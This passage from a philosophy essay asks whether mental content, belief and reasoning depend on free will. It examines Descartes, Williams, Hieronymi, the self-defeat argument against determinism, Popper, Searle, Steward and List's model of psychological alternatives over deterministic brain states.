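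Free will may also be the wrong kind of thing to explain content. Fodor made a similar criticism of the idea that a state acquires its content during a period of training. A teacher trains a child to respond to dogs, and just after the training ends, a fox sets off the child's "dog" state. The fox would have set off the same state if it had appeared the day before. If we appeal to what the teacher meant to show that the child learned "dog" and not "dog or fox", we explain the content of the child's state by the content of the teacher's. Saying that a person's state is about dogs because she freely chose to make it so has the same problem, because she would already have to be able to think about dogs to make that choice.

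David Papineau's account comes closest to including choice. He holds that a belief's content is roughly the condition that guarantees that actions based on the belief will satisfy the desires behind them. If a man who wants food goes to the fridge, the belief he acts on is that there is food in the fridge, because that would make his trip succeed. But the actions need only come from the belief and the desire, so a man who can't stop himself from going to the fridge has the same belief.

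A defender of the free will requirement could still say that free will always accompanies content, even if it does not explain content. We can test this claim by looking for counterexamples.

### States that nobody chooses

Seeing a tree is a counterexample to the local reading of step 3, on which a state is about something only if its owner formed it freely. A woman who turns her head and sees a tree may have chosen to turn, but she didn't choose what she saw. Her experience is accurate if there is a tree and inaccurate if there is only a painted backdrop, so it is about something. Even Gallagher, who defends free will, separates it from the perception that guides movement.

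Intrusive thoughts are also unchosen. A man on a railway platform suddenly thinks of pushing the stranger in front of him. He has no wish to do it, and the thought horrifies him because of what it is about. Similarly, a person with a phobia may be terrified of a house spider that she knows is harmless. We call her fear irrational because its content, that the spider is dangerous, conflicts with what she believes.

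Harry Frankfurt invented the unwilling addict to explain what it is to lack free will. The addict craves a drug and also wants not to act on the craving, but he takes the drug anyway. The craving is for the drug, and a glass of water would not satisfy it. His wish not to act on the craving is about the craving. We can't describe how he is unfree without saying what his desires are about.

What a mental state is about is separate from whether it expresses what the person is really like. A defender of the free will requirement might say, with some reason, that a craving is not really the addict's own, since he does not identify with it, and might say the same of an intrusive thought. But even ownership may not depend on choice. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) discuss the objection that a language model's goals are not its own because training put them there. They reply that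 parents instil many of their children's interests, and that these can still be the children's own. They also doubt that many of us chose our interests on the basis of some further interest.

### Can people decide what to believe?

Beliefs may seem a better case for the local reading, because we do speak of making up our minds. In the Fourth Meditation, Descartes argued that judging takes two faculties. The intellect presents an idea, and the will affirms it, denies it or holds back. People make errors because the will reaches further than the intellect, so they affirm things they do not clearly understand. They are at fault for these errors because they could have held back.

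This makes judgement, but not aboutness, an act of will. For Descartes, the idea that the intellect presents is already an idea of something, such as the sky or a chimera, before the will acts on it. Otherwise the will would have nothing to affirm. Descartes also did not think that freedom always requires an open choice. When he understood something very clearly, he could not help judging it true, and he thought this made him more free.

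Spinoza rejected the division between having an idea and affirming it. In the *Ethics* he argued that having an idea involves affirming something, so nobody can have the idea of a triangle without affirming that its angles add up to two right angles. He thought that when we seem to suspend judgement, we are only noticing that we don't understand the thing adequately. He also denied that anyone has free will, and saw no conflict between this and people having true and false ideas about the world.

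The modern debate largely began with Bernard Williams's paper "Deciding to Believe" (1973). *Descartes and the Voluntariness of Belief* quotes Williams as describing beliefs as "things which we, as it were, find we have". Williams thought that we can't believe at will because of what belief is, since beliefs aim at truth, whereas most people's inability to blush at will is just a fact about how human bodies work. Someone who could believe at will could take up a belief even if it were false. But she could not know that she had acquired a belief this way and still think it true, as holding a belief requires. So she could never know of any particular belief that she had willed it, and Williams argued that she therefore could not know that she had the ability at all.

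Hieronymi (2009), in *Believing at Will*, discusses Jonathan Bennett's counterexample of the Credamites, an imagined community whose members can occasionally will themselves to believe something for which they already have some evidence. They then forget how they came to believe it. A Credamite can know that he sometimes does this, but he can never recognize a particular instance.

Hieronymi agrees that this breaks Williams's argument but denies that the Credamites believe at will. They make themselves believe, and they can do it in one step. The rest of us need more steps, as when someone who wants to believe that the lights are on in her office flips the switch. Needing fewer steps does not make the belief itself voluntary. Similarly, a god who could make soup just by deciding that there should be soup would cook more easily than we do, but not more voluntarily.

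Hieronymi argues that believing and acting commit us to answering different questions, so nothing could be both a belief and an intentional action. If someone believes that the butler did it, we can ask her for reasons to think that he did. A large bribe doesn't answer that question, though it could answer the question of why she raised her hand. Our inability to believe at will is no more a deficiency than an artist's inability to draw a square circle.

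If this is right, the local reading has a problem that has nothing to do with the brain. If "freely formed" means "formed at will", then no possible creature has any beliefs, not even one with libertarian free will. To avoid this, a defender needs a kind of freedom in belief other than voluntary control, and some philosophers do hold that judgement is free by nature.

William Alston argued for a more modest conclusion, that people in fact lack the power to believe at will. He asked readers to try believing that the United States is still a British colony, and pointed out that even an enormous cash reward would not help. *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1 (2011)*, a seminar handout, distinguishes the claim that people can believe at will from weaker forms of voluntarism. Perhaps people can choose what to believe only when the evidence is evenly balanced. That may be true, but it does not save the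 local reading, which would then imply that only those beliefs have content.

Alston thought that if we can't control our beliefs voluntarily, it makes little sense to speak of a duty to believe one thing or another. This follows if nobody can have a duty to do what she can't do. On Hieronymi's view, by contrast, people are answerable even for beliefs they didn't choose, because a belief is their own answer to a question. This seems closer to how we treat one another. If a man believes a vicious rumour on no evidence, we blame him for believing it, even if he never decided to.

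### Creatures without free will

None of this refutes the global reading, which allows unchosen states to have content as long as their owner has free will in some part of life. Williams held a related view about belief. According to the seminar handout, he imagined a machine whose states aim at truth and rest on evidence. The machine has no will, so it can't choose to say something it doesn't think is true. Williams would not credit it with even a simple form of belief.

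That is some support for a link between belief and the will. But Williams was willing to grant the machine a simple form of knowledge, and its states are true or false, so they are about something. The addict's case also suggests that having a will is different from having free will. Williams allowed that animals that can't speak have beliefs in an "impoverished sense".

Animals and infants are a test of the global reading. A honeybee returning to the hive performs a dance whose direction and length correspond to the direction and distance of nectar. If other bees follow it and find nothing there, the dance was wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that human infants appear to have sophisticated abilities involving mental representation before they can understand language. A baby who reaches for a toy seems to see the toy and want it. Few people would say that the baby has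 free will in the sense that matters for praise and blame.

One reply is to deny that such creatures have real content. We can probably accept this for bacteria, and Tyler Burge has argued that theories like Millikan's attribute representation too widely. It is much harder to believe that a baby's desire for the toy is about nothing. The defender might say that babies' mental states have content because babies belong to a species whose members normally grow up to make free choices. This is not absurd, since content also depends on facts outside the individual on Millikan's account. But Millikan's facts about ancestors help to explain why the state has its content, and it is unclear how a choice that the baby may make in twenty years could do that.

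A more promising reply is that these creatures have some freedom. Even fruit flies start turns without a stimulus, and can learn to make fewer of them when turning exposes them to heat. Perhaps a baby who reaches for one toy and ignores another is making a simple choice. If free will in step 3 means this kind of freedom, the global reading may well be true of every creature that has beliefs.

But the argument also needs step 2, the claim that no input-output system has free will. The fly is free in the sense that it can flexibly adjust its behaviour to its circumstances, and an input-output system can do that. If this is what free will means, step 2 is false. If free will means something that no input-output system could have, such as being the ultimate source of one's choices, step 2 may be true, but there is no longer any reason to think the fly or the baby has it. A defender of the argument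 can't use the weaker sense in step 3 to include babies and the stronger sense in step 2 to exclude brains.

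## Do judging and reasoning require free will?

If any mental state needs free will, a judgement made for reasons is the best candidate. A baby can want a toy without weighing anything up, but older people also weigh evidence and reach conclusions. Suppose the woman looks out on another day, after the clouds have gone, and sees a wet pavement. She remembers that the council washes the street on Tuesdays, notices that the car roofs are wet too, and concludes that it has rained. She didn't choose to see the wet pavement, but her conclusion seems more like her own doing, because she could have concluded that the council had washed the street, and anyone can ask her why she didn't.

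Epicurus connected reasoning with free will around 300 BC. In one surviving saying, he argued that a man who thinks everything happens by necessity can't criticise someone who denies it, because by his own account the denial happens by necessity too. *Is Free Will Scepticism Self-Defeating?* (Chevarie-Cossette, 2019) also quotes a passage in which Epicurus complains that the believer in necessity still debates as if his opponent were "himself responsible" for talking nonsense. The Greek for "himself responsible" means "because of himself" rather than because of something outside him.

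Epicurus's saying is weak as a rule about who may criticise whom. Even if everything happens by necessity, criticism may still change the other man's mind. But he was right that we offer people reasons in an argument and expect them to respond, which we don't do with the weather. The worry is that determinism would leave nobody able to respond to reasons.

### Judging as taking on a commitment

Kant gave the idea its classic form in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He argued that we can't conceive of a reason that knowingly takes its judgements from outside itself, because the thinker would then attribute them to an impulse rather than to reason. "Reason must look upon itself as the author of its own principles," he wrote, and so a rational being must regard itself as free. Knaster (1986), in *How the Self-Defeating Argument Against Determinism Defeats Itself*, cites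 this passage alongside one where Kant admits he could not prove that anyone actually has this freedom.

Someone adding up a bill has to treat the total as something still to be found, although arithmetic has already fixed it. In the same way, the woman has to treat the question of whether it rained as open while she thinks about it, but it doesn't follow that she could have reached a different answer.

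In the twentieth century several philosophers turned Kant's thought into a theory of what judgement is. Wilfrid Sellars argued in 1956 that when we say someone knows something, we are placing them in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say and others can challenge it, rather than describing an inner state as a biologist might. Robert Brandom illustrates the point with a parrot trained to squawk "red" at red things. The parrot may be as reliable as a child, but a child who says that something is red takes on a commitment. She has to accept that it is coloured, withdraw the claim if it turns out to be green, and give her reasons if asked.

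John McDowell's *Mind and World* (1994) extends this to perception. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. A person who knows they are equal can't stop them from looking unequal, but she can refuse to judge that they are unequal. For McDowell, her experience is passive but still has the content that the lines are unequal. It has this content only because she can also use the same concepts actively, when she makes up her mind or revises her views. McDowell uses Kant's word "spontaneity" for this active power and treats it as a kind of freedom.

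This is the most serious support for step 3. It explains how the content of a perception that nobody chose could depend on a freedom that the perceiver exercises elsewhere, as the global reading requires. A drawback is that McDowell accepted that animals that can't reflect on their reasons lack this kind of content, even though they are sensitive to their surroundings. The baby reaching for a toy would lack it too.

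Whether this helps the whole argument depends on what kind of freedom is meant. In "Freedom and Constraint by Norms" (1979), Brandom took from Kant and Hegel the idea that to be free is to be bound by norms and not only subject to causes. Someone who learns a language submits to its rules about what is correct, and in return she can say and want things that no one without a language could. On Brandom's account, people who follow norms are still subject to causes. The same performance can have a causal explanation and also be a move in a social practice, depending on how a community treats it. Sellars was a compatibilist. McDowell contrasted reasons with natural laws as two ways of making sense of things, and he didn't suggest that neurons break natural laws when people think.

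A commitment can have causes and still be binding. Suppose a man promises to return a book. His upbringing made him the sort of person who makes such promises, but the promise is still his, and his friend can hold him to it.

So if free will in step 3 means answerability to reasons, a person with an input-output brain may well have it, which would make step 2 false. To keep both steps, a defender must show that people can't answer to reasons if earlier causes fix what they think. Many philosophers have tried to show this by arguing that determinism is self-defeating.

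### The self-defeat argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

(i) If determinism is true, sufficient causes from before a person's birth lie behind each of her beliefs.

(ii) If so, she holds her beliefs because of those causes and not for reasons.

(iii) A belief that she doesn't hold for reasons is not rational.

(iv) So if determinism is true, no belief is rational, including the belief in determinism.

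Even if the self-defeat argument works, it doesn't show that determinism is false. Chevarie-Cossette distinguishes two ways for a belief to defeat itself, using an imaginary philosophy student called Tommy. If Tommy believes that he has no beliefs, his believing it makes it false. If he believes that he won't acquire any justified beliefs today, he may be right, but then that belief isn't justified. The self-defeat argument is meant to show that belief in determinism defeats itself in the second way, so determinism might be true even if nobody could rationally believe it.

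People tend to distrust the argument because it is so short. Boyle (1987) defends a version of it in *Is Determinism Self-Refuting?* but concedes that it "has the appearance of sophistry". Nearly all the disagreement is about premise (ii), which its defenders have supported in different ways.

The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane argued in 1932 that if chemical processes in his brain produce his opinions, then "they are determined by the laws of chemistry, not of logic," and so nobody could know materialism to be true. He retracted the argument in 1954 in "I Repent an Error". Popper (1977), in *A Revised Form of J. B. S. Haldane's Refutation of Materialism*, explains that the argument fails because a computer can work in full accordance with the laws of logic even though the laws of physics govern everything it does. Haldane was wrong to treat chemistry and logic as alternatives, because an account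 of a calculator's circuits and an account of its arithmetic can both be correct.

C. S. Lewis made a similar argument in *Miracles* (1947) against naturalism, the view that nature is all there is. He imagined two men who think a dog is dangerous, one because he has often seen it muzzled and the other because he has feared black dogs since one bit him in childhood. The first explanation supports the belief, but the second discredits it. Lewis concluded that if naturalism is true, every belief is like the second man's, because irrational causes would fully explain it.

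Elizabeth Anscombe replied to Lewis at the Oxford Socratic Club in 1948. She pointed out that a cause can be non-rational without being irrational. We distrust beliefs that come from phobias or wishful thinking because we have found that these often lead people astray. We haven't found this about brain activity in general, which lies behind good reasoning as well as bad. She also argued that what counts as a full explanation depends on the question. To find out whether a proof is valid, we need to look at the proof, and a complete history of how its author's neurons fired would not tell us. Lewis rewrote the chapter for a later edition.

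James Jordan gave what Boyle considers the most persuasive version of this argument in "Determinism's Dilemma" (1969). Jordan accepted that rational judgements have causes without which they would not occur, but objected to the claim that they have sufficient causes. Jordan argued that if sufficient causes fix both what someone believes and what she counts as good evidence and sound inference, they have "no assured congruence" with what really is good evidence. She could then believe something true only by luck.

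*Determinism, Freedom, and Self-Referential Arguments* (Boyle, Grisez and Tollefsen, 1972) discusses two earlier replies to arguments of this kind, one from A. J. Ayer and one from Adolf Grünbaum. Ayer held that "because" has different senses in "she believes it because of her brain" and "she believes it because of the evidence", so both can be true. Grünbaum thought that people like Jordan confuse causing a belief with forcing it on someone, since the decisive cause of a belief may be the person's awareness of the evidence. He added that if a person's beliefs had no definite causes, she would have no reason to think they described the world correctly.

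Grünbaum's reply goes further than Ayer's distinction between two senses of "because" by giving reasons a causal role. If you ask someone why she thinks Italian is the most beautiful language, Chevarie-Cossette notes, she might mention the time she spent in Italy, which explains her belief, or the colourfulness of the language, which is meant to justify it. Both answers can be correct. But having a justification isn't enough to believe something *for* a reason if something else causes the belief. The reason has to make some difference.

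Anyone who denies that reasons could have this role is relying on the exclusion argument, which holds that if an outcome has a sufficient physical cause, reasons have no effect on it. This problem doesn't depend on determinism, because reasons would also have no effect if neurons fired partly by chance and only neural activity affected the outcome. So Chevarie-Cossette advises people who deny free will not to base their view on the claim that we act because of natural events *rather than* for reasons. That claim would undermine their own beliefs, but they can reject free will without it.

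Jordan replied to the calculating machine example that engineers build calculators to match standards of correctness, but nobody built human beings that way. So if causes determine us, Jordan argued, we cannot tell whether our beliefs match the standards. Boyle and colleagues reject determinism but still think this argument begs the question. A determinist can explain how people became able to reach the truth, for example by saying that the ability helped them survive. Alvin Plantinga has argued that unguided evolution selects for useful behaviour whether or not the beliefs behind it are true. That is a real challenge to the evolutionary explanation, but it is no less of a challenge if brains are partly random.

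### Popper and the faulty computer

Popper agreed that computers defeat Haldane's argument and tried to repair it in a dialogue. One speaker is a physicalist, who thinks only physical things exist, and the other is an interactionist, who thinks minds and bodies act on each other. The interactionist first notes that computers follow logic because human minds designed them to. The physicalist replies that natural selection and schooling shaped our brains to reason well, much as an engineer shapes a computer.

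The interactionist then asks whether computers and brains ever make mistakes. The physicalist says that of course they do, and the interactionist asks what standard they fall short of. The physicalist suggests other computers or logic textbooks, but these contain mistakes too. The physicalist then suggests the principles that nearly all logicians accept. The interactionist asks whether logicians accept these principles because they are valid, or whether the principles are valid because logicians accept them. The physicalist sees that the first answer would admit a standard beyond what people are disposed to do, and instead identifies the standards of logic with habits of inference that have proved useful in the struggle for life.

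Popper objects that validity is not the same as usefulness, because a valid inference never leads from true premises to a false conclusion but can easily lead from a useful theory to a useless truth such as "1 = 1". The physicalist also proposes building a good logical computer and defining the standards of logic as the relation between its inputs and its outputs. But the computer might break down, and its faulty outputs would then be correct by definition. The interactionist concludes that the standards are abstract, and that they affect the physical world because people and machines that conform to them do better.

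Popper concluded that materialists have no right to say that rational argument supports their view, because the standards of argument are an illusion if materialism is true. He didn't claim to have refuted materialism.

The question about the faulty computer is a good one, and it resembles the problem of how Joan can be mistaken when a fox makes her think of a cat. But neither determinism nor free will has much to do with it. However much free will a logician has, when she makes a mistake in a proof we can still ask what standard she failed to meet, and her freedom doesn't help us answer. A determinist can also accept that there are abstract standards of logic, just as she can accept that there are prime numbers. Popper's argument is a problem only for people who think that everything is physical and can't find another account of correctness.

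Popper also thought that the abstract standards must act on the world through nonphysical minds. A mathematician who tries to refute a true theorem will keep failing, even if no one has yet proved it or thought of it. McMullin, in a 1992 thesis on artificial intelligence, points out that a theorem-proving machine would fail in the same way. The machine is physical, and its axioms and rules of inference are enough to explain its failure.

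Popper had put the point more strongly in *Objective Knowledge* (1972), where he wrote that if physical determinism is true, we deceive ourselves when we think the force of an argument has persuaded us to accept it. O'Hear's *Reply to Glassen* (1984) defends a criticism of this passage. Popper grants that a machine can follow logic even if every step it takes has a physical cause, but denies that a person whose thoughts are caused in the same way believes anything rationally. O'Hear disagrees, and it is hard to see why physical causes would stop the person from being rational if they don't stop the machine from following logic. Perhaps the person understands what she is doing and the machine doesn't, but that would be a reason to think her more rational.

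The neurophysiologist John Eccles, who wrote *The Self and Its Brain* (1977) with Popper, had argued that anyone who denies free will either freely chooses to deny it, which is a contradiction, or is merely producing an automatic response. Patricia Churchland replied in a short article in *Mind* in 1981 that if determinism is correct, our reasoning has causes, but it doesn't follow that we fail to reason. She compared Eccles to a vitalist, who thinks that living things contain a special vital spirit and might argue that anyone who denies the spirit must be dead and therefore can't be denying anything. This argument assumes that only a vital spirit could explain life, which is the point in dispute.

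In *Two Recent Self-Referential Arguments*, Smith thinks that Churchland misdescribes her opponents as believing that free actions have no causes, when they need only deny that the causes are sufficient. Smith still agrees with her main charge that defenders of the self-defeat argument assume from the start that reasoning can't have sufficient causes. They need an independent argument for that.

Popper replied in *Mind* in 1983 that he had already dealt with Churchland's objection. In an online discussion of the exchange, Pound's *Is Determinism self-refuting?* (2018), one contributor argues that Popper had dealt with a different objection. Popper's dialogue supports this reading, since it deals at length with what makes an inference valid, whereas Churchland's point was that a person can follow a valid inference even if every step has a cause.

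### Arguments from what we ought to believe

Some philosophers accept that a belief can be both caused and held for reasons, and base the self-defeat argument on duty instead. We tell people that they ought to drop a belief when the evidence is against it. If "ought" implies "can", this makes sense only if they could have believed otherwise.

Robert Lockie argues in *Free Will and Epistemology* (2018) that if determinism is true, no one could have reasoned differently, so we can't hold anyone responsible for reasoning badly. If no one is responsible for unjustified beliefs, he concludes, no one has justified beliefs either. Chevarie-Cossette offers a simpler version that leaves out responsibility. If nobody can ever believe otherwise, nobody has any obligations about what to believe. Without obligations no belief can be irrational, and if no belief can be irrational, none can be rational,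 so all beliefs would be arational, as a table is.

A rational belief doesn't require the power to believe otherwise. Most of us couldn't disbelieve that 2 + 2 = 4, yet we believe it rationally. Chevarie-Cossette's indirect route avoids this objection because it requires only that irrational people could have done better.

Michael Huemer turns this idea into a short proof against hard determinism. He assumes that we should believe only the truth, and that we can do whatever we should do. If hard determinism is true, we can do only what we actually do, so we do whatever we can do. It follows that if hard determinism is true, we believe only the truth. But Huemer believes he has free will, so if hard determinism is true, he does have free will, which contradicts hard determinism.

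The proof is valid, but it looks like a trick because it uses the belief in free will as its example, when any false belief would do. Some people believe that the earth is flat, so by the same reasoning, if hard determinism is true, the earth is flat. The premises imply that nobody in a deterministic world would ever hold a false belief. A hard determinist will naturally reject one of the premises about what we should believe, and Huemer replies that we presuppose these premises whenever we try to think something through.

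Ordinary cases are evidence against the premise that "should" always implies "can". Chevarie-Cossette mentions a dean who can't get to a meeting because of a car accident. The accident excuses the dean, but attending was still the dean's professional duty. Similarly, a conspiracy theorist may be unable to stop believing contradictions, and we still call him irrational. "You should believe only the truth" may also state a standard that applies to people who can't meet it, just as a shot that lands off the target is a miss even if the archer lacks the skill to hit it.

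Chevarie-Cossette is reluctant to accept that epistemic duties are only like rules of etiquette, because then it would not matter in itself whether anyone followed them, and having true beliefs does seem to matter. The hard determinist therefore has to admit that people can believe otherwise or give up the principle that "ought" implies "can" altogether, including in morality. This is a problem for hard determinists because many of them use that principle to argue that no one is to blame for anything. Compatibilists avoid it because they hold that people can do otherwise in the sense that "ought" requires.

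Boyle and colleagues reject the earlier versions and argue that determinists rely on an "ought" in making their own case. Determinists offer a hypothesis that explains our experience of choosing and treats it as an illusion. To prefer this to taking the experience at face value, they have to appeal to a rule of simplicity such as Ockham's razor, which says that one ought not to multiply entities without need. A person can follow or ignore this rule, whereas anyone who understands a contradiction must reject it. On a determinist account, causes make one side say "you ought to accept determinism" and other causes make the other side say the reverse, and neither "ought" excludes the other. Boyle and colleagues conclude that determinists who think their view superior rely on a norm that people can follow or ignore, and that only free choice could account for such a norm.

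Boyle and colleagues conclude only that someone can act freely, not that anyone ever has. They compare this to the case of a sleeper who is asked "Can you respond?" and mumbles "No". The answer is false because it is itself a response, even if the sleeper never wakes up.

Smith objects that determinists reject free choice because they think it is false or the arguments for it are too weak, not because it breaks a rule of rationality. The last step also has a gap. If two calculators show 12 and 13 as the sum of 5 and 7, their circuits fix both answers equally, but 12 is right and 13 is wrong, and a faulty component explains the error. So a thing can meet or miss a standard without choosing to, and the two sides of a dispute aren't equally good just because both have causes.

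The most ambitious version is Panagiotou's *A rationalist argument for libertarian free will* (2020). Kant concluded that we must regard ourselves as free, and Panagiotou argues that we really are. To be rational in the full sense is to respond to reasons, and reasons determine what we ought to think or do. An "ought" applies to a person only if, at that time and in those circumstances, she is able to comply with it and also able not to, and neither would be an accident. Panagiotou argues that only libertarian free will gives anyone both abilities. Without it, the argument goes, we could not be rational and would know nothing. Since knowledge is possible, we must have libertarian free will.

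Panagiotou openly assumes several things that others dispute, including that "ought" implies "can" and that a belief is justified only by reasons the believer has access to. The result is suspicious because it would prove so much. Libertarian free will is incompatible with determinism, so if the argument worked, anyone who knows anything could work out by reflection alone that the world is not deterministic. Potter and colleagues had to argue about chaos and the information in a finite region of space, and the question is still open. It seems more likely that one of the assumptions about "ought" is too strong.

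### Being moved by the evidence

A good reasoner wants the evidence, together with the state of her brain, to settle what she concludes, though all these arguments suggest that this would be bad for our thinking. William James and Robert Nozick noted that it is not irrational to be forced to a conclusion by a knockdown argument. The woman saw a wet pavement and wet car roofs and concluded that it had rained. If the roofs had been dry, she would have concluded that the council had wet the pavement. So she could have concluded otherwise in a way that is compatible with determinism. Being able to reach the opposite conclusion from the same evidence, memories and standards would only make her less reliable.

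The same goes for some actions. Chevarie-Cossette describes a heroin addict in rehabilitation who takes the safe dose that a doctor gives him. He acts rationally, whether or not he could have refused it.

A critic can reply that the evidence must be the reasoner's own. If earlier causes supplied everything she thinks with, perhaps none of her reasons are her own. Chevarie-Cossette accepts part of this. Inspector Japp, a detective in Agatha Christie's stories, would be irrational to conclude that the killer is a woman based on an earring he doesn't know about. The earring has to become part of his evidence, which happens when he notices it. He doesn't have to be responsible for noticing it, for whatever led him to notice it, and so on back to his birth. Some people who deny free will demand an endless chain like this before they will blame anyone for an action. In theories of justification,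 the demand for support ends sooner, either at beliefs that need no further support or at a set of beliefs that support one another.

People's thinking doesn't always follow the evidence. Japp, for example, might suspect the butler because he dislikes butlers. His belief would then be faulty because of its particular cause, and the remedy would be a better cause.

### What an unjustified belief is about

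Even if one of these arguments succeeds and nobody in a deterministic world has a justified belief, the determinist would still believe that determinism is true. Her critics rely on this, because they couldn't call her belief unjustified if it had no content. Similarly, a man who is certain that a horse will win because he dreamt it has an unjustified belief, but it is still about the horse. So the self-defeat argument could at most show that *justified* belief needs free will, whereas step 3 claims that every belief, desire and perception needs it.

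A defender of step 3 might try to fill the gap with Davidson's argument that we can interpret someone as having beliefs only if we find her largely consistent and largely right about the world around her. On this view, a creature with no rationality would have no beliefs, so an argument showing that we have no rationality would also show that our mental states have no content.

But these arguments don't threaten rationality in Davidson's sense. Panagiotou distinguishes responding correctly to reasons from mere coherence, or how well someone's attitudes fit together, and the argument for free will concerns only the former. Determinism doesn't prevent people from having beliefs that fit together, or mostly true beliefs if their surroundings reliably cause them. Panagiotou objects that if rationality were only coherence, conspiracy theorists would be model thinkers. That is a good reason to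 want more from rationality than coherence, but conspiracy theorists still have beliefs about things such as the moon landing.

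## Does having beliefs and goals presuppose being able to choose?

Beliefs also explain what people do. The woman took the umbrella because she believed that it was raining and wanted to stay dry. According to List, anyone who explains her behaviour in this way assumes that she had a choice. If that is right, defenders of step 3 have a reason why a creature with beliefs and desires must also have alternatives, which theories of content and arguments about reasoning failed to give them.

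### The options in an explanation

According to List, explaining an action by the agent's beliefs and goals assumes that she has several options, evaluates them in light of her goals, and picks one on that basis. The evaluation can be slow and careful or quick and instinctive. A political scientist who explains why people voted for one party assumes that they could have voted for another, and an economist who explains what shoppers bought assumes that they could have bought something else. List adds that when we ask why someone did something, we usually want to know why she did it rather than something else, a comparison that requires her to have had other options.

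This shows only how we explain behaviour. In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List argues that the options are real. He claims that our best explanations of human behaviour depict people as agents with goals, alternatives and control over their actions, and that we can't do without this depiction. He adds that if our best explanations need something, and it is compatible with the rest of science, we may provisionally take it to be real. Physicists believe in fields and forces on the same grounds.

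Two taxi rides illustrate the first premise. One driver takes a passenger to Victoria Station, and the next day another takes the same passenger to King's Cross. It would be extremely hard to describe what the trips have in common in terms of neurons, muscles and engine parts, but it is easy if we say that both drivers understood where the passenger wanted to go and meant to get there.

List's argument supports something close to the global reading of step 3, though it covers only beliefs and desires that explain actions. List mentions a hypothetical "experience machine" that has experiences but never chooses or controls anything. If its experiences are about anything, the machine has states with content even though it has no options.

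List also uses the link in the opposite direction from the defender of step 3, reasoning that since people clearly have beliefs and goals, they have options. To conclude instead that people have no beliefs, the defender must show that an input-output brain leaves them no options of the kind these explanations require.

### Searle's gap

Searle reached a similar presupposition by considering what it is like to act. When we act for reasons, we normally don't experience the reasons as enough to cause the action. Searle called this "the gap", and in *Freedom and Neurobiology* he located it in three places: between the reasons and the decision, between the decision and the start of the action, and, in longer actions, between starting and continuing to the end. The woman has a reason to take the umbrella but still has to decide to take it. Having decided, she still has to reach for it, and if she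 plans to carry it to work, she has to keep carrying it.

Searle (2007), in *Neuroscience, Intentionality and Free Will*, argued that nobody can act without presupposing that the gap between our reasons and what we do is real. If a diner tells the waiter that he is a determinist and will wait to see what he orders, his refusal to choose is itself an action, and it makes sense to him only if he takes himself to be refusing freely.

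But Searle thought that this presupposition might be false. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas had claimed that scientists contradict themselves if they rely on their own free decisions while proving that nobody makes any. Searle replied that one can consistently start from an assumption and end by refuting it. A neuroscientist could assume that colours are real while studying colour vision and still conclude that they are a systematic illusion. Searle thought it an open empirical question whether the brain is deterministic. If it is, he wrote, free will is "a massive illusion" and we have performed every voluntary action of our lives under a false presupposition.

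Discovering that the gap between reasons and decisions isn't real would be disturbing, but people would still have beliefs and desires. Searle described wanting another glass of wine and also wanting to be sober for the drive home. Both desires are processes in his brain, and they conflict because of what they are about, whether or not the gap is real. The gap also comes after the reasons, so the reasons must already be about something when the agent decides.

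### Steward on settling what happens

Helen Steward, a philosopher at the University of Leeds, thinks that the presupposition is true and that determinism is therefore false. In *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012) she argues that determinism would rule out action itself, including the actions of cows and spiders. Eagle, in *AJP Book Note*, a review of the book, sets out her main argument, which runs roughly as follows:

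1. If determinism is true of everything, the future is not open.
2. If some animals move themselves, the future is open.
3. Some animals do move themselves.
4. So determinism is not true of everything.

The second premise depends on Steward's idea of settling. She holds that to act is to settle whether something happens, such as whether one's leg moves now, and that nobody can settle what earlier events have already settled. In a 2023 interview with Stephen Law, she contrasted herself with a cup on her desk. The cup's properties and surroundings dictate what it does, but she can make things go one way when they really could have gone another. She claims that physical laws constrain what she does without dictating it, not that agents break those laws.

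Law suggested that the success of physics gives us inductive evidence for determinism. Steward replied that planets are an unusually orderly case. If someone releases a hundred-dollar bill in St Mark's Square, nobody can say where it will land, even knowing the wind speed and direction. This weakens the inductive argument, but unpredictability is not evidence against determinism.

In *Agency and Incompatibilism*, the philosopher Randolph Clarke objects to the idea of settling because he thinks there are two kinds of settling. He imagines reading about the Kennedy assassination to find out whether Oswald acted alone. When he makes up his mind, he settles whether he believes that Oswald did. If determinism is true, conditions at the beginning of the world were already sufficient for him to form this belief at that moment. But he had not made up his mind before then, so he can settle the question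 in one way even though the past has settled it in the other.

Steward (2014), in *Replies to Randolph Clarke, John Bishop and Helen Beebee*, concedes that "settle" has both senses, but replies that the stronger one is part of our concept of an agent. She regards this as an empirical claim that developmental psychologists can help to test. She thinks children come to see an agent as something that can move its own body, has some kind of subjective life, has at least simple intentional states such as wanting and perceiving, and settles some of its own movements.

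Even if children do think of agents like this, the concept might be wrong in one respect. Eagle points out that people once thought a well-adapted animal was the work of a designer, and kept calling animals well adapted after they stopped believing in the designer. Similarly, if physicists discovered that deterministic laws govern every particle in an animal's body, we would still call the animal an agent. This seems right, and it is a serious problem for an argument that infers indeterminism from the existence of agents.

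Steward's account also doesn't establish step 3. She holds that agents have intentional states, but it doesn't follow that everything with intentional states is an agent.

### How a fixed brain could leave two futures open

List (2023), in *Agential possibilities*, agrees with Steward that agents need real alternatives, but doesn't want human agency to depend on how physics turns out. List therefore looks for the alternatives at the level of psychology.

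Suppose, as a toy model, that a system can be in four exact physical states, or microstates. Microstate 1 always leads to 3, and microstate 2 always leads to 4. In the notation for input-output systems, *f*(1) = 3 and *f*(2) = 4, leaving out the input because it is the same in both cases. Suppose also that microstates 1 and 2 are arrangements of the woman's neurons whose difference is too small to matter to her psychology. In both she sees rain, wants to stay dry and has not yet decided what to do, so a psychologist would describe both as the same mental state, A. In microstate 3 she takes the umbrella (B), and in microstate 4 she leaves it behind (C).

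| Level of description | Present state | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| physical | 1 | 3 |
| physical | 2 | 4 |
| psychological | A (1 or 2) | B (3) or C (4) |

Each physical microstate has exactly one successor, but mental state A can be followed by B or by C. The physical description is deterministic and the psychological one is not, although there is no mental difference without a physical one. Scientists often group microstates this way. For example, many different arrangements of molecules have the same temperature, and a physicist who knows only the temperature of a gas can't say where any molecule will go.

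The model proves that determinism in the neurons does not entail determinism in psychology. Whether it gives the woman a choice is more doubtful.

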